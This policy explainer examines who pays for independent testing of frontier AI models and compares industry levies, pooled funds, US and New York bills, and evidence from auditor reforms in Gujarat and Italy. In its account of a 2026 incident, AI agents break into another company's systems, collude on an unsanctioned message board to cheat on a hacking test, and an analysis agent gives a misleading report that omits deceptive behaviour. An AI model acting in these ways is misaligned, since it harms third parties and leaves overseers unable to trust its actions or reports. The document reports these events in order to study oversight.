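# Industry levies and pooled funds to pay for independent AI evaluation

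## Who pays for independent AI evaluation now, and what a levy would change

An industry levy is a compulsory charge that a government places on the firms in one industry for a stated purpose. Under one proposal for overseeing advanced AI, the companies that build the most capable models would pay a levy into a pooled fund, and a regulator or other neutral body would use the money to pay outside organisations to test those models for dangers. At present, the companies mostly choose their own evaluators and often pay them.

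A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Legislators usually draw the line by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, and sometimes by revenue as well. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser test and counts a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or audits its safety practices, and an evaluation is one such test or audit.

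For its first Frontier Risk Report, the nonprofit evaluator METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to judge whether AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) might deliberately cause harm inside the company running them. It looked at what harmful actions the agents could take, why they might try, and whether they would get the chance. The four developers gave METR access to the models' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) and to unpublished evidence about the risks. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its non-public evidence could appear in the public version.

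### Where the money comes from

In the developer-pays model, the firm under assessment hires and pays an evaluator, much as a listed company pays its financial auditor. Commercial assessment firms already work this way. Schellman, whose chief executive wrote *Schellman CEO* (Desai 2026), sells accredited AI assurance services. OpenAI engaged outside advisers in the summer of 2026, after its own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, these advisers included the security firm CrowdStrike, which helped validate OpenAI's key findings and presumably charged for the work.

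OpenAI also arranged for METR and a second research group, Redwood Research, to investigate how the agents had behaved. METR (2026) took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its standing policy, but accepted free API credits, which are prepaid access to a developer's models for outside programs. METR estimates that it used roughly $400,000 worth. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, far more than a small team could read closely in the time available, so they had models do much of the reading. The $400,000 is based on list prices, and providing that usage may well have cost OpenAI less.

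Developers have granted credits on this scale more than once. In a post about its own security, METR (2026) describes how an attacker stole a key to one of its accounts in March 2026 and, over three weeks, ran up usage worth approximately $600,000 on credits that a developer had also granted for free. METR says nobody noticed partly because it was not paying for the tokens, so its spending had no natural ceiling. An evaluator can therefore depend heavily on a developer while receiving little of that support in cash.

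Philanthropy pays for much of what credits cannot. METR pays its staff from donations, so it can turn down fees. Donations let an evaluator work without being paid by the developer, but donors can change their priorities, and nothing obliges them to give more as the number of models grows.

Governments pay for some testing out of their own budgets. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a US executive order of June 2026 that created a voluntary framework in which developers and the government examine the cybersecurity implications of new models before release. The order gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for deciding which models it covers (Defense One, 2026). Staff may be as scarce as money. The order relies on the U.S. Tech Force, a federal recruitment scheme, for more cyber specialists, and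 the scheme had taken on 10 people by late May.

### How the payer can shape the findings

Payment by developers can bias evaluators even without bribery. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from one developer, and a harsh report would cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 65%. By publishing it, the evaluator loses $500,000 in expected income over the following year, and more if other developers read the report and hire someone milder. An honest evaluator may accept that loss. But because developers do the hiring, evaluators who soften their reports a little will tend to have more clients over time. Evidence from other kinds of auditing suggests that such incentives do influence auditors.

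Price competition can do similar damage. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible audit market has to protect auditors who do the work properly from rivals who undercut them by doing less. Its author has a commercial interest in rules that favour established firms, but the reasoning holds up because a developer that wants only a certificate has little reason to pay for a search that might find problems.

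The scope of an evaluation can also be restricted, and the Hugging Face investigation is the best-documented case. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that virtually all the data came from 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident. OpenAI has, however, described related behaviour in training from May onwards and a compromise of its infrastructure that continued after 13 July. The agreement confined the investigators to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's inquiry and planned fixes. The investigators still produced damaging findings within those limits. About 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on a hacking test, and 700 of them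 joined the attack.

Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how much the investigation's limits mattered. One objected that METR and Redwood's access to future incidents, and their free tokens, depend entirely on OpenAI's goodwill, and that OpenAI could redact content it disliked. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back when the first batch of data proved inadequate. Greenblatt thanks OpenAI and calls the arrangement an excellent precedent. Both views can be right, since the investigation told the public a good deal it would not otherwise have learned, but within limits that OpenAI set.

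The free credits may also have affected the method. METR did most of its analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a small part in the attack. In a footnote quoted by readers on LessWrong, METR reports that one analysis agent gave a misleading account because it did not say that some behaviour was plainly malicious and deceptive. METR caught the error and found no specific evidence that the omission was intentional. Still, an evaluator with its own budget could more easily have paid to check the analysis with a rival company's model.

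No one paid a fee in any of this, which complicates the case for a levy, because OpenAI's influence came from its control of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes the same pattern across the industry, where developers grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Several of that paper's contributors work for evaluators, including METR, so they know these contracts first-hand and would also gain from better terms.

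### New demands for audits, with the choice left where it was

Governments have begun to ask for outside audits without changing who picks the auditor. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. The accord named no auditors and was not legally binding, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) pointed out.

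On 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each undertook to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to a White House statement quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company will also aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Each company has four weeks to find an auditor and can choose its own, which makes this an almost pure case of developer-pays.

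*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, credits California's 2025 transparency law, SB 53, with inspiring similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). Requiring audits, in Illinois or elsewhere, increases demand for auditors, but it reduces developers' control over them only if legislators also stop developers from choosing and paying their own auditors.

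Licensing can also leave developers free to choose a lenient evaluator. In August 2026 California's legislature passed SB 813, under which a state agency would, by 1 January 2028, certify private evaluators as "independent verification organisations", the term used in recent US bills. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) rightly discusses the bill alongside METR's $400,000 of tokens. Certification can keep incompetent evaluators off the list, but a developer that may pick anyone on it can still look for the most lenient.

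### Following the money through a pool

A levy-funded pool would rearrange these relationships. Designs differ, but in a simple version the money and the report would travel like this:

1. The legislature decides which firms must pay and fixes the levy base, the quantity (revenue, say, or training compute) from which a collector works out each firm's charge. A developer owes the same amount whatever an evaluator finds, so it can no longer reward or punish anyone by paying or withholding a fee. **Link cut.**
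2. The payments go into a single fund, and no evaluator's income comes from one identifiable client. With perhaps six firms paying, though, the largest may supply a big share of the total, and all of them have reason to lobby over the fund's size and rules. **Link weakened.**
3. The fund administrator, the body that runs the pool, assigns an evaluator to a developer. Shopping for a lenient one stops here. **Link cut.** Whether the administrator also sets the questions and the period under study depends on the powers that the law grants. Without them, the developer keeps its control of scope.
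4. The evaluator goes to the developer for access to models, records and staff. Money does not help much at this stage, because only the developer holds them. **Link left in place.**
5. The evaluator sends its report to the administrator. The developer will normally see a draft, to correct mistakes and protect trade secrets, and may press for softer wording while it does so. **Link left in place**, though the administrator can settle disputes.
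6. The administrator pays for the work and decides who gets the next assignment. The evaluator need no longer hope for repeat business from the developer. **Link cut.** It now has a reason to please the administrator instead, which is an improvement only if the administrator wants to hear bad news.

A pooled fund would not remove every tie between evaluators and developers, so other safeguards would still be needed. An evaluator that sells other services to a developer would still risk losing that business, and its staff may hope for jobs at the developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between evaluators and developers, and disclosure of financial relationships. They also want alternatives to payment by the audited company explored urgently.

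Applying the six steps to the Hugging Face investigation shows the limits of a purely financial remedy. A fund could have sent METR or another evaluator without waiting for OpenAI to arrange it, and could have paid for a larger team. It could also have paid for the tokens, though some of the levy would then have gone back to OpenAI as revenue unless the evaluator used another company's model. But it could not have bought access to the internal model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had locked away and did not sell. An evaluator would have needed OpenAI's consent or a legal right of entry to examine that model.

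### Three things a levy can pay for

People who speak of making industry pay for AI oversight may have quite different things in mind.

A levy can cover a regulator's own costs, including the salaries of officials who write rules, read companies' filings and bring enforcement cases. It also pays for any testers on the regulator's staff. This spares taxpayers the expense and may give the regulator a steadier budget, but it doesn't change the contracts between developers and any private evaluators they still hire.

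A levy can instead support **a body that inspects evaluators**. In criticising the White House accord, Desai in effect asks who audits the AI auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit US listed companies. Such a body could hold evaluators to a standard and strike off the bad ones. Developers would still choose and pay their evaluators, so evaluators would still have a commercial incentive to be lenient, but they would also risk punishment for it.

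Third, a levy can pay **the evaluators themselves**. Only this use removes the links listed above, and it demands the most from the administrator, who has to decide which models need testing, find competent people, set a fair price and judge the results. One charge can fund all three uses, and a regulator might reasonably want them all. In the Hugging Face case, the first use would have paid for officials to read the investigators' report, the second for someone to ask whether seven days of data were enough to support its conclusions, and the third for the investigation itself.

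## Levies and pooled funds proposed or enacted for frontier AI since 2023

From 1 January 2027, New York will charge large frontier developers for the cost of administering the RAISE Act, its AI safety law. The money will go to the regulator, and the state has set none of it aside for outside evaluators. Members of Congress have proposed similar charges. The idea of a pooled fund for evaluation work has come mainly from researchers and the companies themselves.

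### Early schemes, 2023 to 2025

Ross Gruetzemacher, Alan Chan, Kevin Frazier and colleagues proposed a body that would bring developers and outside evaluators together in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (2023). They complained of perverse incentives, too little variety among evaluators and poor use of evaluators' effort. A consortium could probably divide up the work better. Whether it would improve the incentives depends on who controls its money, since developers would be members.

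Later in 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. The four companies and several philanthropists paid into the fund, which was set up to make research grants, including some for better ways to test models. Contributions were voluntary, and funding research into testing methods is different from commissioning an evaluation of a particular model before its release.

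California came closer to a levy with SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Early drafts would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state government and let it charge developers fees to cover its costs. Legislators removed the division that August but kept a requirement that developers pay for an outside audit every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

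Koivula and Tlaie proposed a dedicated AI Assessment Fund in July 2025. Legislators have taken up fees more quickly than funds of this kind.

### New York's assessment

New York's charge comes from section 1428 of its General Business Law, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026). A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the costs before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but does not cover its safety practices. The developer renews it every two years, or sooner if these details or the model's ownership change.

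The state then recovers its operating expenses from the large developers "in pro rata shares", but section 1428 does not specify what the shares should be proportional to. If the work costs $6 million a year and six developers file, equal shares would be $1 million each. If the state based shares on revenue instead, a developer that earned half of the group's total would owe $3 million. Officials will have to choose a method before they send out the first bills.

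The charge covers all direct and indirect costs of administering the developers' obligations under the law, so the budget can grow with the work. An official might argue that these costs include hiring an outside tester to check a developer's claims, and Section 1428 does not clearly rule that out. But the section creates no fund for evaluators and no procedure for assigning them, so a regulator who wanted to build a pool from the charge would have to devise both.

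The penalties are small for the companies concerned. A developer that fails to file, or to correct false information, risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. If a developer fails to pay its assessments, the state may levy an amount equal to what it owes. If that means only the original debt, the developer loses little by paying late. The ban on operating without having paid is a much stronger threat, if officials are willing to enforce it against a company whose models many New Yorkers rely on.

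### A federal fund that could pay for testing

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal AI law. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) would give a legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. CAISI's director could charge "reasonable fees" to both large frontier developers and the independent verification organisations (IVOs) that CAISI would license, though a news report by ArcaMax mentioned only the fees from IVOs.

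The director would set the fees by formal rule, after public comment, at levels meant only to recover CAISI's costs. The money would go into a separate Treasury account, the Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation Fund. CAISI could spend it without yearly approval from Congress and carry over any unspent money.

The fund could use developers' money to pay for government testers and for oversight of private ones. CAISI's listed functions include assessing AI systems, supporting red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), licensing IVOs, reading their reports and disciplining those that break the rules. CAISI might also be able to hire a private evaluator for a study of its own. The fund would not cover the compulsory assessments. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion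 Draft)*, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to retain a licensed IVO themselves.

Turning this into a pooled fund for evaluators would take fairly few changes. CAISI would hire the IVO instead of the developer doing so, and the fund would be expressly allowed to pay the IVO's bill. Dropping the fee on IVOs would also make sense. A commercial IVO can pass the fee on to developers through its prices, but a nonprofit that takes no money from developers, such as METR, would have to pay it from donations.

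Fees were meant to cover only part of CAISI's costs. The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, compared with a current appropriation of $15 million, according to a Q&A from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). An authorisation only permits the spending, and Congress must provide the money in a later vote. The fee clause leaves unclear whether the director must subtract appropriated money before calculating what developers owe. If CAISI cost $100 million and Congress provided $60 million, developers would expect to share the remaining $40 million, but the clause refers simply to the costs that CAISI incurs.

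Two other provisions would have limited what the money could achieve. CAISI's powers would have expired three years after enactment, leaving little time to recruit specialists and build tests. CAISI also could not have published information that a developer supplied for its work without that developer's consent, and no government could have used the information to regulate the activity it described.

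### From full cost recovery to a registration fee

Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan proposed a bill with a far smaller fee, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The House referred it to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would move oversight to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), this official would have to charge large frontier developers enough to offset the expenses of administering "this subsection", which deals only with registration.

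Registration closely resembles New York's filing. Each developer would state its names, addresses, owners and contacts every year, and the Under Secretary would publish a list of those that had filed. If the work took two officials and cost $500,000 a year, and ten developers registered, each would owe $50,000. The penalty for not paying is $10,000 a day, so the penalties on an unpaid $50,000 bill would exceed the fee within a week.

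The registration fee does not cover most of the office's work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, lists duties that include licensing IVOs, reviewing safety incident reports, adjusting the law's thresholds and advising on emergency orders to suspend a model. The Under Secretary would also have 180 days to write several sets of rules. For all of this, the office would depend on whatever money Congress chose to provide.

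The clause also does not specify an account for the money. A federal agency must normally deposit what it collects in the Treasury's general fund unless Congress has provided otherwise. The fee might therefore save taxpayers a small amount without adding to the office's budget. The June draft avoided this problem with a separate fund.

None of the fee clauses compared here provides for paying private evaluators from a pool for the assessments that developers must undergo.

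| Scheme | Who pays | What the money may buy | Who chooses the evaluator | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (early drafts, 2024) | Developers | The costs of a state Frontier Model Division | The developer, once the bill required audits | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| RAISE Act, section 1428, New York | Large frontier developers, pro rata | The state's costs of administering the law | Section 1428 provides for no evaluator | Enacted; section 1428 takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
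| Great American AI Act | Large frontier developers and IVOs | CAISI's costs, including its own testing and the licensing of IVOs | The developer, from a list of licensed IVOs | Discussion draft of June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Large frontier developers | The registration scheme | The developer; the largest must use a licensed IVO | Not enacted; Trahan has published a revised version |

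### Independence without a pool

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors tried to protect evaluators from pressure by means other than a levy. The July text sets requirements for two tiers of developers. A large frontier developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must hire a third party every year to audit whether it follows its own published safety framework. A very large one, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period, must also retain a licensed IVO to judge whether that framework and the company's other safeguards are adequate.

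For the annual audit, the developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer could still pay an auditor in full for a critical report and hire a more lenient one the next year.

The IVO tier is considerably stricter. A very large developer would have to give its IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not press for softer wording before the government saw it. Each report would have to describe any limits on the IVO's work. In the Hugging Face investigation, an IVO could have asked for data from outside the dates OpenAI chose and told the government if OpenAI refused.

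These rules deal with access and influence over drafts, which a levy would leave alone, so the two approaches complement each other.

The bill relies on the threat of losing a licence rather than on changing who pays. The Under Secretary's rules would have to provide for revoking an IVO's licence if models it had verified failed to meet the required level of safety. An IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. This gives IVOs a good reason to report problems in writing. But the threat works only if someone discovers the failure, and a lenient evaluator might collect fees for years before a dangerous model caused visible harm.

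Other sanctions against a careless IVO are weak. Under the bill, people harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO over a model it had assessed only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and they would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. There is a case for some protection, since few firms would do the work if one missed flaw could bankrupt them. But with so much immunity, holding IVOs to account would depend almost entirely on how closely the Under Secretary supervises them.

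The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. This might serve as a back-check, a second and independent test of the IVO's work, but the clause does not require a different IVO to carry it out. The clause also does not specify who pays, though the developer presumably would, because the Under Secretary may tell it to "obtain" the assessment. A modest levy could fund these repeat tests and let the government choose who does them, without changing the main contracts.

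The sponsors evidently saw that independence might be a problem. The Under Secretary could license only applicants that had shown their independence from the AI industry, and IVOs would have to report their sources of funding. A firm whose main customers were a handful of AI companies would find it hard to show such independence. The bill also asks the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, to report every year on the market for IVOs, including threats to their independence. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, adds that these reports would recommend ways to preserve that independence. If Congress passed the bill in this form, one of the reports might well propose pooled funding.

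### The December bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three frontier AI bills that had been proposed in Congress by early December. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, with an evaluation regime and the power to block dangerous models, but they differ in who would do the testing.

- Trahan's **revised FRONTIER Act** still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not put his name to this version.
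- The **MONITOR Act** also uses IVOs, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.
- The **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would test models before the companies used or released them.

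Published accounts of these bills concentrate on powers and standards. Neither Hashim and colleagues nor the SAFE AI Act announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), discusses fees. In the announcement, Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, says the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes to check their work". How the government would pay for this outside review deserves as much attention as powers and standards, since stationing evaluators permanently inside several companies would cost far more than running a registration desk.

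The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in safety transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, and Trahan's office named the RAISE Act as one of the laws it was meant to address. If that clause had displaced the RAISE Act's duties, New York's levy would have had little left to fund. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws, so the levy looks safer than it did in the summer.

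Congress has very little time to act on any of these bills. Any that haven't passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them. A federal levy would therefore arrive after the White House's deadline for companies to hire auditors, when those auditors would already have an interest in protecting their contracts.

### Other ways to pay

The main alternative to a pool is a competitive market of licensed verifiers. Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, praises the July bill for letting competing IVOs improve their methods and letting the government revoke the licence of one whose work fails in practice. The strongest argument for competition is that it could keep testing methods up to date. AI models change quickly, and a single fund administrator that commissioned the same tests every year could fall behind. But when developers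 hire the evaluators, competition also rewards leniency. A pool could keep the competition but have its administrator, rather than developers, choose among rival evaluators based on the quality of their past work.

Others would have the government do the testing. Before the SAFE AI Act, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed an evaluation programme inside the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers that use more than a set amount of training compute would have to submit their models for testing before putting them on the market. A government tester doesn't depend on developers for repeat business, and a law can give it access that a private evaluator couldn't buy.

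Staffing is a harder problem than funding. The Great American AI Act draft would have let the Commerce Secretary pay technical experts outside the usual civil service scales, up to a ceiling tied to the Vice President's salary. That ceiling is high for a public servant but well below what frontier developers pay their senior researchers. A levy could fund more posts, but the government could not match those salaries unless Congress also raised the ceiling.

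OpenAI has backed a bigger role for CAISI as well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a blueprint that the company published on 2 June, in the same week as the Great American AI Act draft. The blueprint proposed a stronger CAISI and a federal law that would adopt the main provisions of the state AI safety laws and then override the states. Developers would benefit from dealing with one regulator instead of several. A levy could be part of the same bargain, though developers might then expect a say in how CAISI spent the money.

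That prospect is the best argument for paying evaluators and standards bodies out of general taxation. Under a levy, the agency knows that its budget comes from the companies it oversees. Tax funding makes it less dependent on them, but a Congress that wanted less oversight could simply provide less money. Appropriations can also be modest, as CAISI's $15 million suggests. The Great American AI Act draft combined both sources, which seems sensible because neither Congress nor the industry could then defund the agency on its own.

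Compulsory liability insurance would give insurers a financial reason to fund accurate evaluations of AI models. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has argued for requiring AI developers to carry such insurance. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $500 million and sets its premium based on a 1% chance of a full claim each year, which is an expected annual loss of $5 million. If the real chance is 3%, the expected loss is $15 million, so the insurer has good reason to spend several hundred thousand dollars on an evaluator who would discover this. The SAFE AI Act would strengthen that incentive by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

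Insurance works less well for the largest dangers. The FRONTIER Act counts property damage as catastrophic only when it exceeds $1 billion, twice the $500 million limit of the policy in this example. The insurer loses $500 million whether the damage comes to $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to pay for tests that would distinguish the two. A regulator with a pooled fund could commission those tests.

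## Evidence on whether auditors report differently when a central fund pays them

The case for a pooled fund depends on evaluators reporting more honestly when the firms they assess no longer choose and pay them. The best test of this idea is a two-year field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Auditors reported far more honestly, but the pool was only one of several changes the researchers made at once.

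### The audits that plants bought for themselves

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor had to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, sample the air and waste water, and report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The court had tried to prevent conflicts of interest. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no audit firm could serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. Recent American AI bills rely on similar licensing rules. The court's rules achieved little in Gujarat. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant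 would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Most were textile factories. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

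1. The researchers drew an auditor at random for each plant, and the plant had to accept the result.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an average audit and leave a small profit. The researchers had raised this money for the study, so it did not come from a levy.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings again. Half of these back-checks took place within ten days of the audit visit.
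4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants audited under the old system, without telling the auditors. This let them compare auditors' honesty under the two systems using the same independent measurements.

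### Auditors' reports and plants' pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, whereas the colleges found that 59% did. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. An auditor inventing a reading would presumably choose one in that range, because it would pass without looking suspiciously low.

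Across all eight pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued. At plants under the new system, 39% of auditors' particle readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

Around 30% of plants in each group filed no audit, which could have distorted the comparison. When Duflo and colleagues reweighted the data so that the plants that filed resembled the whole sample, the estimated fall was smaller but still large, at 19 points.

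Some audit firms worked under both systems, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. They found that auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system, so the difference did not come simply from recruiting more honest auditors.

Plants also responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at treated plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the economists' own research network, reports a 28% fall in air and water pollutants. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

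The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose either, because the dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts. An honest report put these plants at the greatest risk of severe penalties. The regulator often let small breaches pass, but threatened closure or ordered the power cut off over 70% of the time when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. They warn that these numbers rest on strong assumptions.

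### How much of this was due to the pool?

The experiment cannot show whether central payment alone changes what auditors report, because every treated plant got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues say they had too few plants to test each part separately. Even the change in payment combined a new source of money with nearly double the amount.

Pooled pay alone would probably not have done much. A plant that could still choose its auditor would look for a lenient one, whoever paid the bill. Without back-checks, an auditor could take a bribe on top of the pool's payment. The higher fee also did not make honest work more profitable on average, because it paid about 21,000 rupees more than the old price, while doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs.

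The second year offers some evidence on the effect of paying auditors for accuracy. When the bonuses began, reported pollution at treated plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the control group. The pool had already been paying these auditors for a year, so pooled pay alone had evidently not made their reports fully accurate. However, the timing of the bonuses was not random. The researchers had also just shown auditors how the formula scored their first-year readings, which may have persuaded some that the back-checks could expose them.

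Back-checks may also improve reporting without a pool. After the colleges began visiting plants under the old system, in which plants chose and paid their own auditors, auditors who had recently been back-checked at such plants reported more accurately there. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. It matters for AI because a regulator could introduce back-checks without waiting for a legislature to create a levy.

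Gujarat has since adopted some parts of the tested reform but not others. In January 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. But by 2019 the regulator had not introduced on-site back-checks, and officials were reviewing the reports from their desks. 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain the delay.

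J-PAL says that plants pay a fixed cost for their audits under the statewide scheme, and a copy of the researchers' grant report on Grantome mentions central payment of all auditors. If both are right, the statewide scheme is much closer to a levy-funded pool than the experiment's pool was. It could have shown how well assignment and fixed fees work without back-checks, but neither 3ie nor J-PAL reports any measurement of the auditors' accuracy since the change.

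Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied Gujarat's model but did not change their own rules. India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 provide for random assignment of auditors, according to Vision IAS's exam-preparation summary, *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Policy Circle's commentary *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the country will also need a central or pooled fee, so that plants do not pay their auditors directly.

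### Changing who chooses without changing pay

A reform in Italy isolates the effect of who chooses the auditor better than the Gujarat experiment does. Outside accountants must review every Italian municipality's budget, and mayors used to control the accountants' appointment through the municipal council. A 2011 law replaced this with a random draw from a public list. It did not change the accountants' pay, which national rules already kept within narrow limits. Each municipality switched when its auditor's three-year term ended, between 2012 and 2015, so economists could compare early switchers with late ones.

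*From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) found that the draw quickly broke the links between auditors and mayors. Before the reform, municipalities reappointed 57% of auditors for a second term, and 31% of auditors lived in the municipality they audited. Both figures fell to about 1%. Municipal budget surpluses rose by 8% and debt repayments by 9%, largely because municipalities collected more property tax.

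The improvement was larger where the outgoing auditor had been in a first term and could still be reappointed. Vannutelli treats this as suggestive, but it is unusually direct evidence that the prospect of reappointment makes auditors lenient.

In a second study of the same reform, *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020) found almost the opposite, with reported surpluses falling and municipalities showing more signs of financial distress. They take this to mean that the new auditors had stopped mayors from making the accounts look better than they were.

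In support, Barone and colleagues use Benford's law, under which the first digit in many sets of genuine figures is most often 1, less often 2, and so on down to 9. Invented numbers tend to depart from this pattern. After the reform, accounts in central and southern Italy followed it more closely, but the researchers found no effect across the country as a whole.

Different methods may partly explain the disagreement. Vannutelli's measure of the surplus leaves out interest payments and transfers from other levels of government, while Barone and colleagues include all revenue and spending. Barone and colleagues also use municipalities in regions outside the reform as a comparison group. Vannutelli excludes these municipalities because their regions set their own fiscal rules, which seems the safer choice.

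A more basic problem is that both studies interpret their results as a sign of better auditing, even though one found larger surpluses and the other smaller ones. Unless someone re-audits a sample of the accounts, it is hard to know which auditors were telling the truth. The Gujarat researchers could check because they had the colleges' measurements.

| Setting | Who chose the auditor | Who paid | Independent re-measurement | Effect on reporting |
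|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | None until the researchers' own test | Auditors falsely passed about 29% of readings |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | A central pool, at a fixed average fee | 20% of readings | False passes fell by about 80% |
| Gujarat since 2015 | Software, at random | Plants, at a fixed fee, possibly through a central payer | No on-site checks by 2019 | Unknown |
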